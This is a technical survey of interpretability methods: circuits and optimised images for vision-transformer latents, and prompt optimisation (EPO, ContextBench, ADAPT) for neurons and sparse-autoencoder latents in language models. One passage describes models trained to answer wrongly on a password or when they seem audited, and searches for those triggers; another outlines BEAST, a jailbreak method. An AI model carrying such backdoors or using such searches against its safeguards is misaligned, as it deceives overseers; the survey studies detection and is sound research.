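The *residual replacement model* is a simplified version of the transformer in which latents stand in for the residual stream at each layer. It is a graph. Each node is a latent, with its activation averaged over all positions, and one extra node per layer holds whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Edges connect latents in neighbouring layers. The importance of the edge from an earlier latent u to a later latent d is

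I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′)

where m is the score of the predicted class (minus the average score of all classes) and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. If m rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, d rises by 2 for each unit of u, and u is 3 above its median, the importance is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. This estimates how much the class score would fall, by way of d, if u dropped to its median.

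To find a circuit for a photograph, the algorithm picks the most important latents in the last layer, then the latents in the layer before that contribute most to those, and so on back to the first layer. The researchers measured how much of the class score each circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

If the full model scores the class at 10, an empty circuit scores it at 2 and the chosen circuit scores it at 8, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. The researchers tested circuits of many sizes on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged the results into one score.

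| Circuit | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents chosen by importance | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Raw neurons chosen by importance | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

Part of this success comes from a correction for the noisy gradients of vision transformers, without which the ViT-B/16 score was 74.2%. The average also includes circuits with far more latents than a person could read, so it doesn't show how faithful a small diagram is. The circuits' internal connections are less complete than the final scores suggest. When the researchers switched off a circuit's latents in one layer, the activations of its later latents fell by about 54%, so much of what drives those latents lies outside the circuit. The graph also doesn't show how attention and the feed-forward layers compute their outputs.

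The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple begins with latents for green, adds round shapes and then round fruit, and ends with a latent that responds only to Granny Smiths. For "freight car", one of the contributing latents responded to graffiti. The researchers switched off one unwanted latent like this for each of seven classes. The transformer became better at distinguishing photographs of the class from photographs with only the misleading object (its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. This is stronger evidence for the labels than any picture could be, because removing the latent had the effect that its label predicts.

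The same method can trace what activates a latent by using that latent's activation as m. The circuit for an upper-curve latent in ViT-B/16 begins with colour-contrast latents, which feed a line detector. Line latents feed a simple curve detector, and line and curve latents together feed the upper-curve latent. Circuits for curve latents in CLIP and DINOv2 also combine lines at different angles. In the position circuits, latents for small areas combine into latents for broader areas, which help detect, for example, the left side of an object.

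### Patches instead of optimised images

To label the latents, the researchers looked at photographs and at the individual patches that activate each latent most. Many latents in early layers respond to only a few patches in an image, sometimes to one. A patch of ViT-B/16 covers 1/196 of the image, so a whole photograph of a street would not reveal that a latent responds to one corner of a window frame, but the corner is obvious when the patches are side by side. For later layers, the researchers also showed the classes of the top photographs and the classes that the latent pushes the classifier towards.

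The researchers decided against optimised images because, in their view, such images help people less than photographs do and are less readable in vision transformers. They cite Borowski's and Geirhos's groups, whose experiments used convolutional networks, so the citations support the first reason better than the second. The decision is still sensible for a survey of 6,600 latents, because showing patches needs no settings for each latent and can't produce noise.

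A patch shows where a latent was active, but attention may have brought in the cause from elsewhere in the image. A plain brown patch might activate a latent because it lies next to a dog's nose. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found an extreme case in DINOv2, where some latents are active everywhere in a photograph except on a particular object. The top patches of such a latent would show unrelated scraps of background, and only a map over the whole photograph would reveal the gap. Examples also mix what causes a response with what merely occurs alongside it, which is why *Sparks of Explainability* recommends MACO images for extracted concepts.

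### Optimised images for latents

Other researchers have optimised images for latents, mostly in DINO models. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, allowing an average of eight active latents per position. Their public viewer, DinoVision, shows an optimised image for each latent alongside maps of where the latent is active. The optimisation starts from the photographs that activate the latent most, as in *Feature Accentuation*, and runs for 1,024 gradient steps with MACO's limit on the strength of the image's component waves. Starting from photographs makes a readable result likely, but much of the image's content then comes from them.

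Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 latents for three models: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from captions much as CLIP does) and a ViT trained on ImageNet. During training, the autoencoder encodes the activations of one model at a time and learns to reconstruct the activations of all three from the result. A given latent therefore stands for roughly the same thing in each model. The group used MACO to make one image per model for the same latent. They show images for curves, crosses, keypads and objects seen from above, and the patterns for simpler latents are larger in DINOv2 than in the other two.

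For a latent that responds to brown grass, some of the models' maximised images also contained birds, although the maps on photographs marked only the grass. The group infers that animals influence the latent. Photographs alone could miss such an influence, but the birds could also be an artefact, because a maximised image can contain things that hardly matter at ordinary activations. Testing the latent on photographs of grass with the birds covered up would distinguish between these explanations.

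*Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a web article about a small DINOv3 model, uses pictures of strawberries to check what optimised images suggest about a sparse autoencoder's latents. The autoencoder has about 12,000 latents for the 384 numbers the model uses to summarise a whole image. The optimised images came from gradient steps through an untrained image-generating network, so no photographs shaped them. Two latents gave strawberries: latent 1511 seemed to show a single strawberry and latent 2314 a group. Feeding the model pictures of strawberries in different sizes and numbers confirmed the difference. A large whole strawberry gave latent 1511 an activation of 0.51, but slicing the strawberry reduced it to 0.07. The latent therefore needs a whole strawberry to activate strongly, which the optimised image suggested but could not establish.

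Optimising images for CLIP may be harder. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that images optimised to reproduce a CLIP model's activations were unstable and often became one flat colour. This is only indirect evidence about latents, because the experiment matched whole activation vectors.

None of these projects tested whether people understand latents better than neurons when shown optimised images of each. The images of latents look clearer, and Yamauchi's test also suggests that they are, but it used a network to classify the images, each of which combined six latents. In the residual replacement study, human ratings showed that latents are more coherent than raw neurons, but the raters saw photographs, so the study doesn't show that optimised images reveal this coherence.

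### Unstable dictionaries and missing activations

Training an autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce different dictionaries, so a picture of latent 1511 may show something that a second run would miss or split across several latents. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with ones they trained separately for each model, and counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their patterns was above 0.5. Between 23% and 38% of the latents matched, depending on the model. Some mismatch is expected because the two training goals differ, but the result shows how much the goal affects which latents appear.

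*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each pattern in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. If the only real activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), (1, 1) would be allowed and (−1, −1) would not. Fel and colleagues adopted this constraint for their dictionary of 32,000 patterns. It makes the dictionary more consistent between runs. It should also help visualisation, because it keeps the patterns close to states that the network reaches. However, a stable dictionary can still be a poor description of what the network uses.

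Every autoencoder also loses part of the activations. The DINOv2 dictionary with 32,000 latents explains just over 88% of their variance, and visualising its latents does not show the rest. In the Granny Smith circuit, the unexplained part seemed to contribute significantly to latents in two of the layers.

An autoencoder that reconstructs activations better does not necessarily have more interpretable latents. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 autoencoders on DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP activations, and each explained at least 89% of the variance. To score the latents automatically, they used a captioning model to describe pieces of photographs and a language model to infer from the captions what each latent responds to. The language model then used this inference to predict activations on other photographs. The average correlation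 between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across autoencoders. Other common measures of interpretability gave results that were mostly inconsistent with this one and with each other.

These scores probably make latents look worse than they are. Captions of image pieces lose detail, and a latent for a curve at a certain angle would be hard to describe in words. The first group of autoencoders also had about half of their latents active at once, so they were hardly sparse. Autoencoders with under 1% of their latents active scored between 0.28 and 0.43. Scores from a survey of 16 people had a correlation of 0.62 with the automatic scores, but the survey covered only two latents and 14 usable images.

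A deeper objection is that a feature may be a bounded region of activations rather than a direction. Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may represent a patch by its closeness to a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours, which would make each concept such a region. Maximising along a direction could then push the image's activations past that region, and the result would be an exaggeration that no photograph produces. They present this as a working hypothesis, and their evidence comes from one model.

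### Do the same features recur across architectures?

Curve detectors in vision transformers strengthen the case that different networks learn the same features, which had rested on evidence from a few convolutional networks. Transformers have no built-in preference for local patterns beyond dividing the image into patches, yet latents for curves appeared in transformers trained in three different ways. These transformers also build curve detectors in the same order as InceptionV1, from contrasts to lines to curves, which is harder to explain by chance than similar curve detectors alone.

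In InceptionV1, a curve detector is a single channel, which anyone can find by looking through the channels. In the transformers, it is a latent, which exists only after someone trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations. The transformer holds information about curves, but it may not have a part that corresponds to the channel. The autoencoder may also be partly responsible for the curve latents, since a method that looks for sparse patterns in photographs might find lines and curves in almost any network. Training an autoencoder on a transformer with random weights would show how much the method contributes.

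The curves also differ in size. InceptionV1's detectors in layer 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, while each artificial curve in the transformer test fitted inside a 16 by 16 pixel patch. The transformer's early latents are tied to the patch grid, as the corner detector shows, which a convolutional network doesn't have.

Curves are also among the simplest things in photographs, and any network that recognises objects would probably benefit from detecting them, so their recurrence is weak evidence about whether features for dogs, shopping carts or music recur. Thasarathan and colleagues studied a wider range of features and found more than 1,000 latents that were active about equally often in all three of their models. Their training rewards latents that help to reconstruct every model's activations, which favours shared features. All three models are also vision transformers,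 trained in different ways, so the result can't show whether a convolutional network has the same features. Some latents were active almost only in DINOv2, including ones for lines that converge in the distance and for tilted views of a scene.

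## Optimising text for a neuron in Pythia-12B

Every method so far changes an image a little at each step, which is not possible with text. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can go gradually from green to red, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red".

### Between the words

One way around this is to optimise the tokens' *embeddings* instead. A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a row of numbers from a table M with one row per token. These numbers can change gradually, so gradient steps work on them as they do on pixels. But the result corresponds to a token only if it is a row of M, and it hardly ever is.

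Suppose embeddings have two entries, e₁ and e₂, and the vocabulary has only two words, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A neuron outputs max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 1). Gradient steps might end at (3, 2), where the neuron outputs 4. The nearest word is (1, 0), but the neuron outputs 0 for both words.

The nearest word can also mislead. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) examined lists of embedding vectors tuned to make a language model perform a task. Tuned vectors whose nearest words formed an arbitrary text, even the definition of a contradictory task, could perform within 2% of the best ones.

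### A small model and BERT

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had some success on Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. It consists of two recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. One network predicts the next word and the other predicts visual features of the scene that the caption describes. Optimising embeddings directly gave results whose average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was only 0.24.

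They got better results with a method called *Gumbel-softmax*, which keeps each position a weighted mix of real words. The weights are

p = softmax((log q + g) / τ)

where q holds the current probabilities of the words, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. The network receives the mix pM. Leaving out the noise, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stay the same at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first word gets 99.4% of the weight. The algorithm lowers τ slowly, so it tries out mixtures early on and settles on one word per position at the end.

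The text found by these searches activated neurons more strongly than the best fragments of real captions did. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the best caption fragment, "finish line at a horse", produced an activation of 9.45, while the optimised text, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", produced 13.32. The optimised text is barely coherent, but it shows that the unit responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing, which the captions had not revealed.

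Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same method to BERT, a much larger transformer that Google published in 2018. They started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the neuron most. The search could change the words, so it should have done at least as well as the corpus. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. Usually the outcome was unpredictable, and they could not consistently recover even the starting activation. Early in a run, the mixture of tokens activated the neuron strongly, but much of that activation disappeared when they replaced each mixture with the real token with the largest weight.

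Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely causes. In one run, the token "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but it had a very low weight in the mixture. As the temperature fell, the search could no longer return to it and was left with three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. In another case, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not. A gradient can lead towards "for" only if the activation rises along the way.

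The same optimiser worked fairly well when the goal was to reproduce a whole layer's activations for a known sentence, especially in early layers. For some layers it replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". This suggests that the method was sound and that a single neuron provides too little information to guide the search.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, did not require the result to be a word. They optimised a single input vector for each of 924 BERT neurons, without a regulariser, and then compared each vector with the vocabulary.

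| | Optimised vector | Most activating real word |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Mean length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

Real words activated the neurons about 3% as strongly as the optimised vectors did, and the difference in vector length is too small to explain this. The mean cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the closest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

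Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words and that word-based explanations of neurons are unfaithful. The first claim may be right, but the 3% figure is poor evidence for the second. BERT only ever receives real tokens, so a vector far from all of them shows how the neuron behaves on inputs it never gets. They acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial, like the high-frequency patterns in unregularised images. Their choice of unit may matter too. They maximised entries of the feed-forward layer's 768-entry output, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues got their readable images from the wider layer inside the feed-forward layer.

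Groups of neurons gave better results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum over the vocabulary, and optimised a vector for them together. The word closest to the optimised vector was the original in 67% of cases with 250 neurons, and never with 10. The test is partly circular, as they note, because the word determined the choice of neurons. It still shows that optimisation can end near a real word when the target contains enough information about that word.

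### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) optimise text with an algorithm called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It keeps real tokens at every step instead of moving through the space of embeddings, and uses gradients only to decide which tokens to try. They call the task *dreaming* because "feature visualisation" seemed the wrong name for something with no visual content. They tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model with about 12 billion weights.

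A prompt that maximises activation alone is gibberish, so EPO also rewards fluency, in the way that image methods penalise noise. For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ C(t)

C(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁ … tᵢ)

where f is the activation to raise, p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it, and λ sets how much fluency counts. C is the mean cross-entropy, and exp(C) is the perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, C is 3.9 and the perplexity is 50. Stretches of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat a prompt with a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below about 400, as within the range of ordinary text.

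The best value of λ differs from neuron to neuron, and nobody knows it in advance. EPO therefore uses eight values at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each:

1. Start with eight random prompts, each 12 tokens long.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of L_λ for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the most promising gradients.
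4. Make 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and put in one of its 512 shortlisted tokens.
5. Run all 256 copies through the model. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ. One copy can win several places.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 300 iterations in all.

Step 2 needs a gradient for tokens that are not in the prompt. To get one, the algorithm writes each token as a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by M picks out the token's embedding, so the result is the same as looking it up, but multiplication has a gradient. The gradient is a list g with one number per token in the vocabulary, and replacing token a with token b should change the objective by about

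g_b − g_a

Suppose the current token is "a", with embedding (1, 0), and the alternatives are "your" at (1, 1) and "the" at (0, 1). If the gradient for the embedding at this position is (−1, 2), then g is −1 for "a", 1 for "your" and 2 for "the". The predicted gain is therefore 2 for "your" and 3 for "the". These predictions extend a straight line from "a" to another word and may be far off, so EPO uses them only to make a shortlist and then measures every copy. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) later tested the predictions and found them noisy.

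With a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single-token changes. The shortlist reduces these to about 6,000, of which the algorithm tries 32. A full run evaluates 76,800 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card.

The search often gets stuck. When an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone breaks the word and lowers fluency, although changing both might improve the prompt. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) later described the same limit of single-token changes. To get unstuck, EPO partially restarts every 30 iterations. It draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt for that value and discards the other seven. The prompts are much worse immediately after a restart, but within ten iterations they are typically better than before it at every level of fluency.

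Thompson and colleagues did not tune these settings systematically, and they report that poor settings give prompts that are not fluent at all. A shorter shortlist, for example, made the search converge faster but on less fluent prompts. For simplicity, they scored fluency with Pythia-12B itself, although scoring with a larger model gave prompts that people found easier to understand.

### Prompts that lead to "dog"

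To test the algorithm, Thompson and colleagues first maximised the model's output, much as earlier researchers had maximised a class score in GoogLeNet. They searched for prompts after which Pythia-12B would predict a chosen token. To do this, they maximised the *logit difference*, which is the chosen token's score minus the score of the most likely alternative. When the difference is above zero, the chosen token is the model's top prediction. They rejected any prompt that contained the chosen token in any form, because the search otherwise tended to repeat it.

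These are the results for "dog" from two runs, ordered by fluency.

| Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | 4.51 | the same, ending in "startle your" |
| 1.13 | 94 | 4.54 | the same, ending in "rile your" |
| 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
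| 3.59 | 341 | 5.83 | the same, with "and" for "is" |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | 8.81 | "canine not running", then mostly symbols |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 | "canine reading Bh triv", then mostly symbols |

The table is a *Pareto frontier*, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both measures. Within it, a prompt with a higher logit difference is always less fluent. Of the seven prompts, the sixth has the highest objective when λ = 0.1 (4.57 − 0.1 × 8.81 = 3.69), and the second has the highest when λ = 10 (0.97 − 10 × 4.51 = −44.1).

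A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so at −1.58 "dog" is about a fifth as likely as the model's top prediction, and at 4.62 it is about 100 times as likely as the runner-up. The most informative rows are near the fluent end, where changing "startle a" to "startle your" is enough to make "dog" the top prediction, probably because people write about their own dogs more than their own bears. The last step raises the logit difference only from 4.57 to 4.62, but it nearly triples the perplexity and makes the prompt useless to a reader.

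The results for "grand" are easier to read. One prompt, with a perplexity of 115, describes a retail centre and ends in "speaks during its", which probably leads the model to predict "grand opening".

Neurons were harder to interpret than outputs. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons, which they chose without regard to the results. For neuron 0 of layer 2, the most activating prompt with a perplexity below 100 was "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", and it is hard to tell from this what the neuron detects. The prompts for neuron 3 of layer 17 are more consistent. Most describe the newest hit on TV or streaming, so the neuron may detect that topic, but this is only a guess from a single run.

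For three of these prompts, the researchers also tested which tokens matter by trying 32 replacements at each position and recording how far the activation fell. The layer 2 neuron depended on the last few tokens, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 depended on earlier ones too. Like covering part of a photograph, this test measures causal effects, which helps to separate the tokens that drive the neuron from those included for fluency.

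### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 of layer 10 (L10.N5) in much more depth, with 60 runs from different random starts. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 varied from 0 to 8.6. A single run on text can therefore miss what the neuron responds to. The random start mattered much less in the small image networks that Erhan and colleagues studied.

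The strongest prompts show that the neuron responds to "example", "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", and to the Spanish word "ejemplo". It also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", and to "example" with a line break in the middle. Some prompts combine several of these phrases.

| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
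| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| example, | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| (* ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |

Thompson and colleagues report that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate the neuron even more strongly than the single phrases. They suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately and that its activation grows with the number present. "Example f.ie.", which probably never occurs in the training data, would then activate one mechanism for "example" and another for "i.e.". This is a useful hypothesis about the earlier layers, and a list of ordinary sentences might not have prompted it.

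The published prompts support it only weakly, because all their other words also differ. "So for example" in a fluent sentence gives an activation of 7.34, nearly the same as "example f.ie." in a garbled one, and the two highest activations come from prompts that end in ordinary phrases. A cleaner test would keep the first part of a prompt fixed and change only the phrase at the end. Another test would trace the weights, as the OpenAI team did for curve detectors.

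The earlier words may matter too. Four of the 14 published prompts contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign, including the two with the highest activations. Random starts would rarely produce this. Perhaps the neuron responds most to examples that explain a quantity, in which case "example neuron" is too broad a label. The percentages could also just make "for example" more fluent. The replacement test used on the other neurons would help to decide, but the study does not include one for L10.N5.

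### Compared with searching a corpus

The usual way to study a neuron in a language model is to run a large corpus through the model and read the top-activating examples. Like the photographs for image networks, these examples have the weakness of depending on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The neuron seemed to encode one thing based on its top sentences from a set of 164,246 Quora sentences, another based on those from Wikipedia, and a third based on those from a collection of books. Many other neurons behaved the same way.

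Thompson and colleagues compared their prompts for L10.N5 with the 64 top-activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The prompts covered the same range of fluency and activation as the examples and extended far beyond it. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of real text, the optimised prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any in the corpus. The 60 runs evaluated about 55 million tokens of prompts, roughly a ninth of the number in the corpus search, though they also had to compute gradients.

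Optimised prompts activated neuron 1000 of layer 3 more strongly than the top corpus example, which had an activation of 4.6. The study gives less detail about this neuron.

In a broader test, the researchers drew 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers and searched for prompts that aligned with them, comparing EPO with 1,024 random prompts and a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest alignment. When they kept only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus did slightly better. The advantage of dreaming therefore lies mostly outside ordinary text, and the gain for L10.N5 at normal fluency may not be typical. The test also measures how well the search works, not how interpretable its results are, since a random direction may not mean anything.

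Dreaming mainly adds rare and unnatural triggers. A corpus of 500 million tokens may well contain "exmaple", but it would be easy to miss among thousands of ordinary uses of "for example". EPO finds it by repeatedly trying small changes to text that already activates the neuron. Text such as "example f.ie." would almost never turn up in a corpus of any size.

A single corpus scan can cover thousands of neurons, whereas EPO has to be run separately for each one. At 200 seconds a run, running it once for each of 1,000 neurons would take about 56 hours, and the L10.N5 results show that one run is not enough.

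The study did not test whether the prompts help anyone predict a neuron's behaviour. For images, higher activation did not mean better predictions.

### Below an activation of 5

L10.N5 is polysemantic, and the label "example neuron" fits only its strong activations. Nearly everything that activates it above 5 is a phrase related to examples. Many other prompts produce activations up to 5, and Thompson and colleagues did not try to describe them.

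This limits the result in two ways. The study does not report how often the neuron exceeds 5 on real text. If the neuron is mostly active at low levels, as curve detectors are, the label describes a small part of what it does. The variation between runs also becomes a bigger problem, because a run that stops at 2.4 returns a prompt from the range where the neuron responds to many different things. A researcher who ran EPO only once could easily attach the wrong label.

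Even the text that most strongly activates neuron 1000 of layer 3 has no clear theme. The neuron responds to words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list items such as "1:" and "2:", and to the word "depending". Using a different method, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that a language-model unit previously labelled with one concept responds to several distinct ones.

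EPO gives some variety by accident, because different random starts get stuck at different prompts. A term that rewards differences between prompts, like the diversity term for images, might show weaker meanings more reliably. Thompson and colleagues proposed looking for prompts that activate the same neuron through different earlier units. They also thought sparse autoencoder latents would make better targets than neurons, but did not try them.

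## Optimising text for sparse-autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B

Polysemantic neurons make optimised prompts hard to read, so Thompson and colleagues hoped to move on to sparse-autoencoder latents. The first trials were in 2024, on GPT-2 Small and the first 2B model of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. EPO's prompts mostly resembled the text that activates each latent in a corpus, and Cardoso and colleagues later described them as moderately interpretable. Some prompts cast doubt on a latent's label. For example, one latent had seemed to respond to prohibitions, but the prompts optimised for it were mostly about meetings.

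Later studies use Gemma 2 2B because Google has published sparse autoencoders for all its layers, under the name Gemma Scope. The studies below use autoencoders that reconstruct the residual stream from 16,384 latents per layer. For each latent, the public website Neuronpedia shows the corpus text that activates it most, how often it is active and an automatically generated description, so researchers can compare an optimised prompt with this text without scanning a corpus themselves.

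### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues picked 102 of these latents by hand, all from layer 15 or deeper, to vary in three ways.

| Property | Question | Example at the low end | Example at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation density | How many tokens activate the latent? | Phrases about age | The word "I" |
| Vocabulary diversity | How varied are those tokens? | The word "off" | German text |
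| Locality | Is it active on one token or over a long stretch? | A question mark | Fictional text |

Each property has three levels, which gives 27 combinations, with at least two latents in each.

They also extended EPO in two ways, both using a second language model to repair garbled prompts. Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and replaces part of the population with new prompts it writes, some of them paraphrases and some based on a new guess at what the latent responds to. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 iterations, it keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, keeps each remaining token with a probability of 25%, and has LLaDA rewrite the rest.

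Graham and colleagues compared these with plain EPO and with *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), the token-swapping method that EPO extends. GCG does not reward fluency. The researchers also had GPT-4o write prompts on its own from Neuronpedia's description and top examples. Each score below is the activation divided by the highest activation in the corpus examples.

| Source of the text | Mean score | Latents on which it beat the corpus text |
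|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | about 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 17% |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | – |

The extensions improve modestly on plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting did better on 60% of the latents and worse on 37%, and EPO-Assist did better on 57% and worse on 38%.

The mean scores are somewhat suspect. Scores are divided by the corpus maximum, so no corpus example should score above 1, yet one scored 35.4. The reference value must therefore be wrong for at least one latent. The percentages don't depend on this scale, but they do depend on what counts as fluent. Graham and colleagues accepted any text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, whereas Thompson and colleagues set the limit at 6. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, and one of the prompts for "dog" that consisted mostly of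 symbols had a cross-entropy of 8.81. Part of the optimised text's lead over corpus text may therefore come from text that nobody would write. With the stricter limit, the corpus had done slightly better than EPO on random directions in Pythia-12B.

Vocabulary diversity affected the scores most. The EPO methods' lead grew with diversity, while the scores for GPT-4o and the corpus examples stayed low. Perhaps this is because a latent for many related words leaves more combinations to find than a latent for a single word such as "off". All methods scored higher on latents that are active over a phrase than on latents for single tokens.

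EPO prompts corrected a misleading impression in two published cases. The corpus examples for one latent were mostly about recent celebrities, but EPO prompts naming famous people from the past produced higher activations. For another, Neuronpedia's description misled GPT-4o, while the EPO prompts pointed to the digit 1. Graham and colleagues did not count how often this happens across the 102 latents.

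Another ContextBench task shows how such a search gets stuck. Graham and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, then used EPO to search for prompts that make wrong answers likely. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases. It never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", because a search that changes one token at a time is not rewarded until the whole phrase is present.

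Choosing a better target can help more than improving the search. Another model answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO failed to find such prompts by optimising for wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect these prompts from the model's activations, and had EPO maximise activation along the classifier's direction. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers almost every time. Training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an investigator would not normally have.

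### How ADAPT searches

ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues released in February 2026, tries to avoid getting stuck by starting from better prompts and keeping several searches separate. It combines GCG with ideas from BEAST, an existing method for getting past a chatbot's safety training. BEAST uses no gradients. It runs a *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of prompts, extends each with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and keeps the best results.

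Adding tokens only at the end of a prompt works badly for latents. Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent at the last token, so each added token moves the place of measurement. In their hypothetical example, a latent is active only on the token "foo", with an activation of 8 when "foo" comes right after "called" and 5 otherwise. Adding "called" to the end of "the foo" gives an activation of 0, while adding another "foo" gives 5, so the search drifts towards "the foo foo foo". Inserting "called" before the last token gives "the called foo" and an activation of 8.

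The full procedure has these steps:

1. Start three separate groups of prompts from single tokens. In each group, run a beam search that keeps 30 prompts and tries 32 extensions of each, either at the end or at a random place in the middle.
2. Take the best prompts that each group found at any stage, and improve them for 25 iterations.
3. At each iteration, choose one of two ways to change a token, with equal probability. One draws the replacement from the 512 tokens with the most promising gradients, as GCG does. The other draws it from the model's own predictions for that position, and inserts it if the prompt is still shorter than 10 tokens.
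4. Measure each changed prompt's activation and subtract a penalty for poor fluency.
5. Keep the two best prompts of every group. Give the remaining places to the prompts that improved most on their group's previous best, up to a limit for each group.
6. Repeat from step 3, and return the prompt with the highest activation.

Step 5 protects groups that are behind. A prompt that raises its group's best score from 2 to 5 gets a place before one that raises another group's best score from 9 to 9.5. Without separate groups, small variations of one early success would soon fill all the places. There are four free places before a gradient step and 14 before a step that uses the model's predictions, which takes less compute because it needs no backward pass.

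The penalty in step 4 grows during the run. At iteration k its weight is

λ_k = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s (k − k_mid)))

where k_mid is the iteration at which it rises fastest and s sets how sudden the rise is. With the cross-entropy C(t) from the previous section, a prompt t scores

f(t) − λ_k × max(0, C(t) − τ)

so a prompt below the threshold τ loses nothing. Cardoso and colleagues set λ_max to 3. A prompt whose cross-entropy is 2 above the threshold loses almost nothing early on, 3 points at k_mid and nearly 6 at the end. Latents in later layers typically reach much higher activations, so a penalty of this size probably matters less there.

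### The comparison on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT, GCG, BEAST and EPO on latents from layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. They took over Graham and colleagues' three properties but computed them from Neuronpedia's data instead of judging by hand. Density is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. The other two are

locality = average over the top examples of (highest activation / sum of activations)

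diversity = number of different peak tokens / number of top examples

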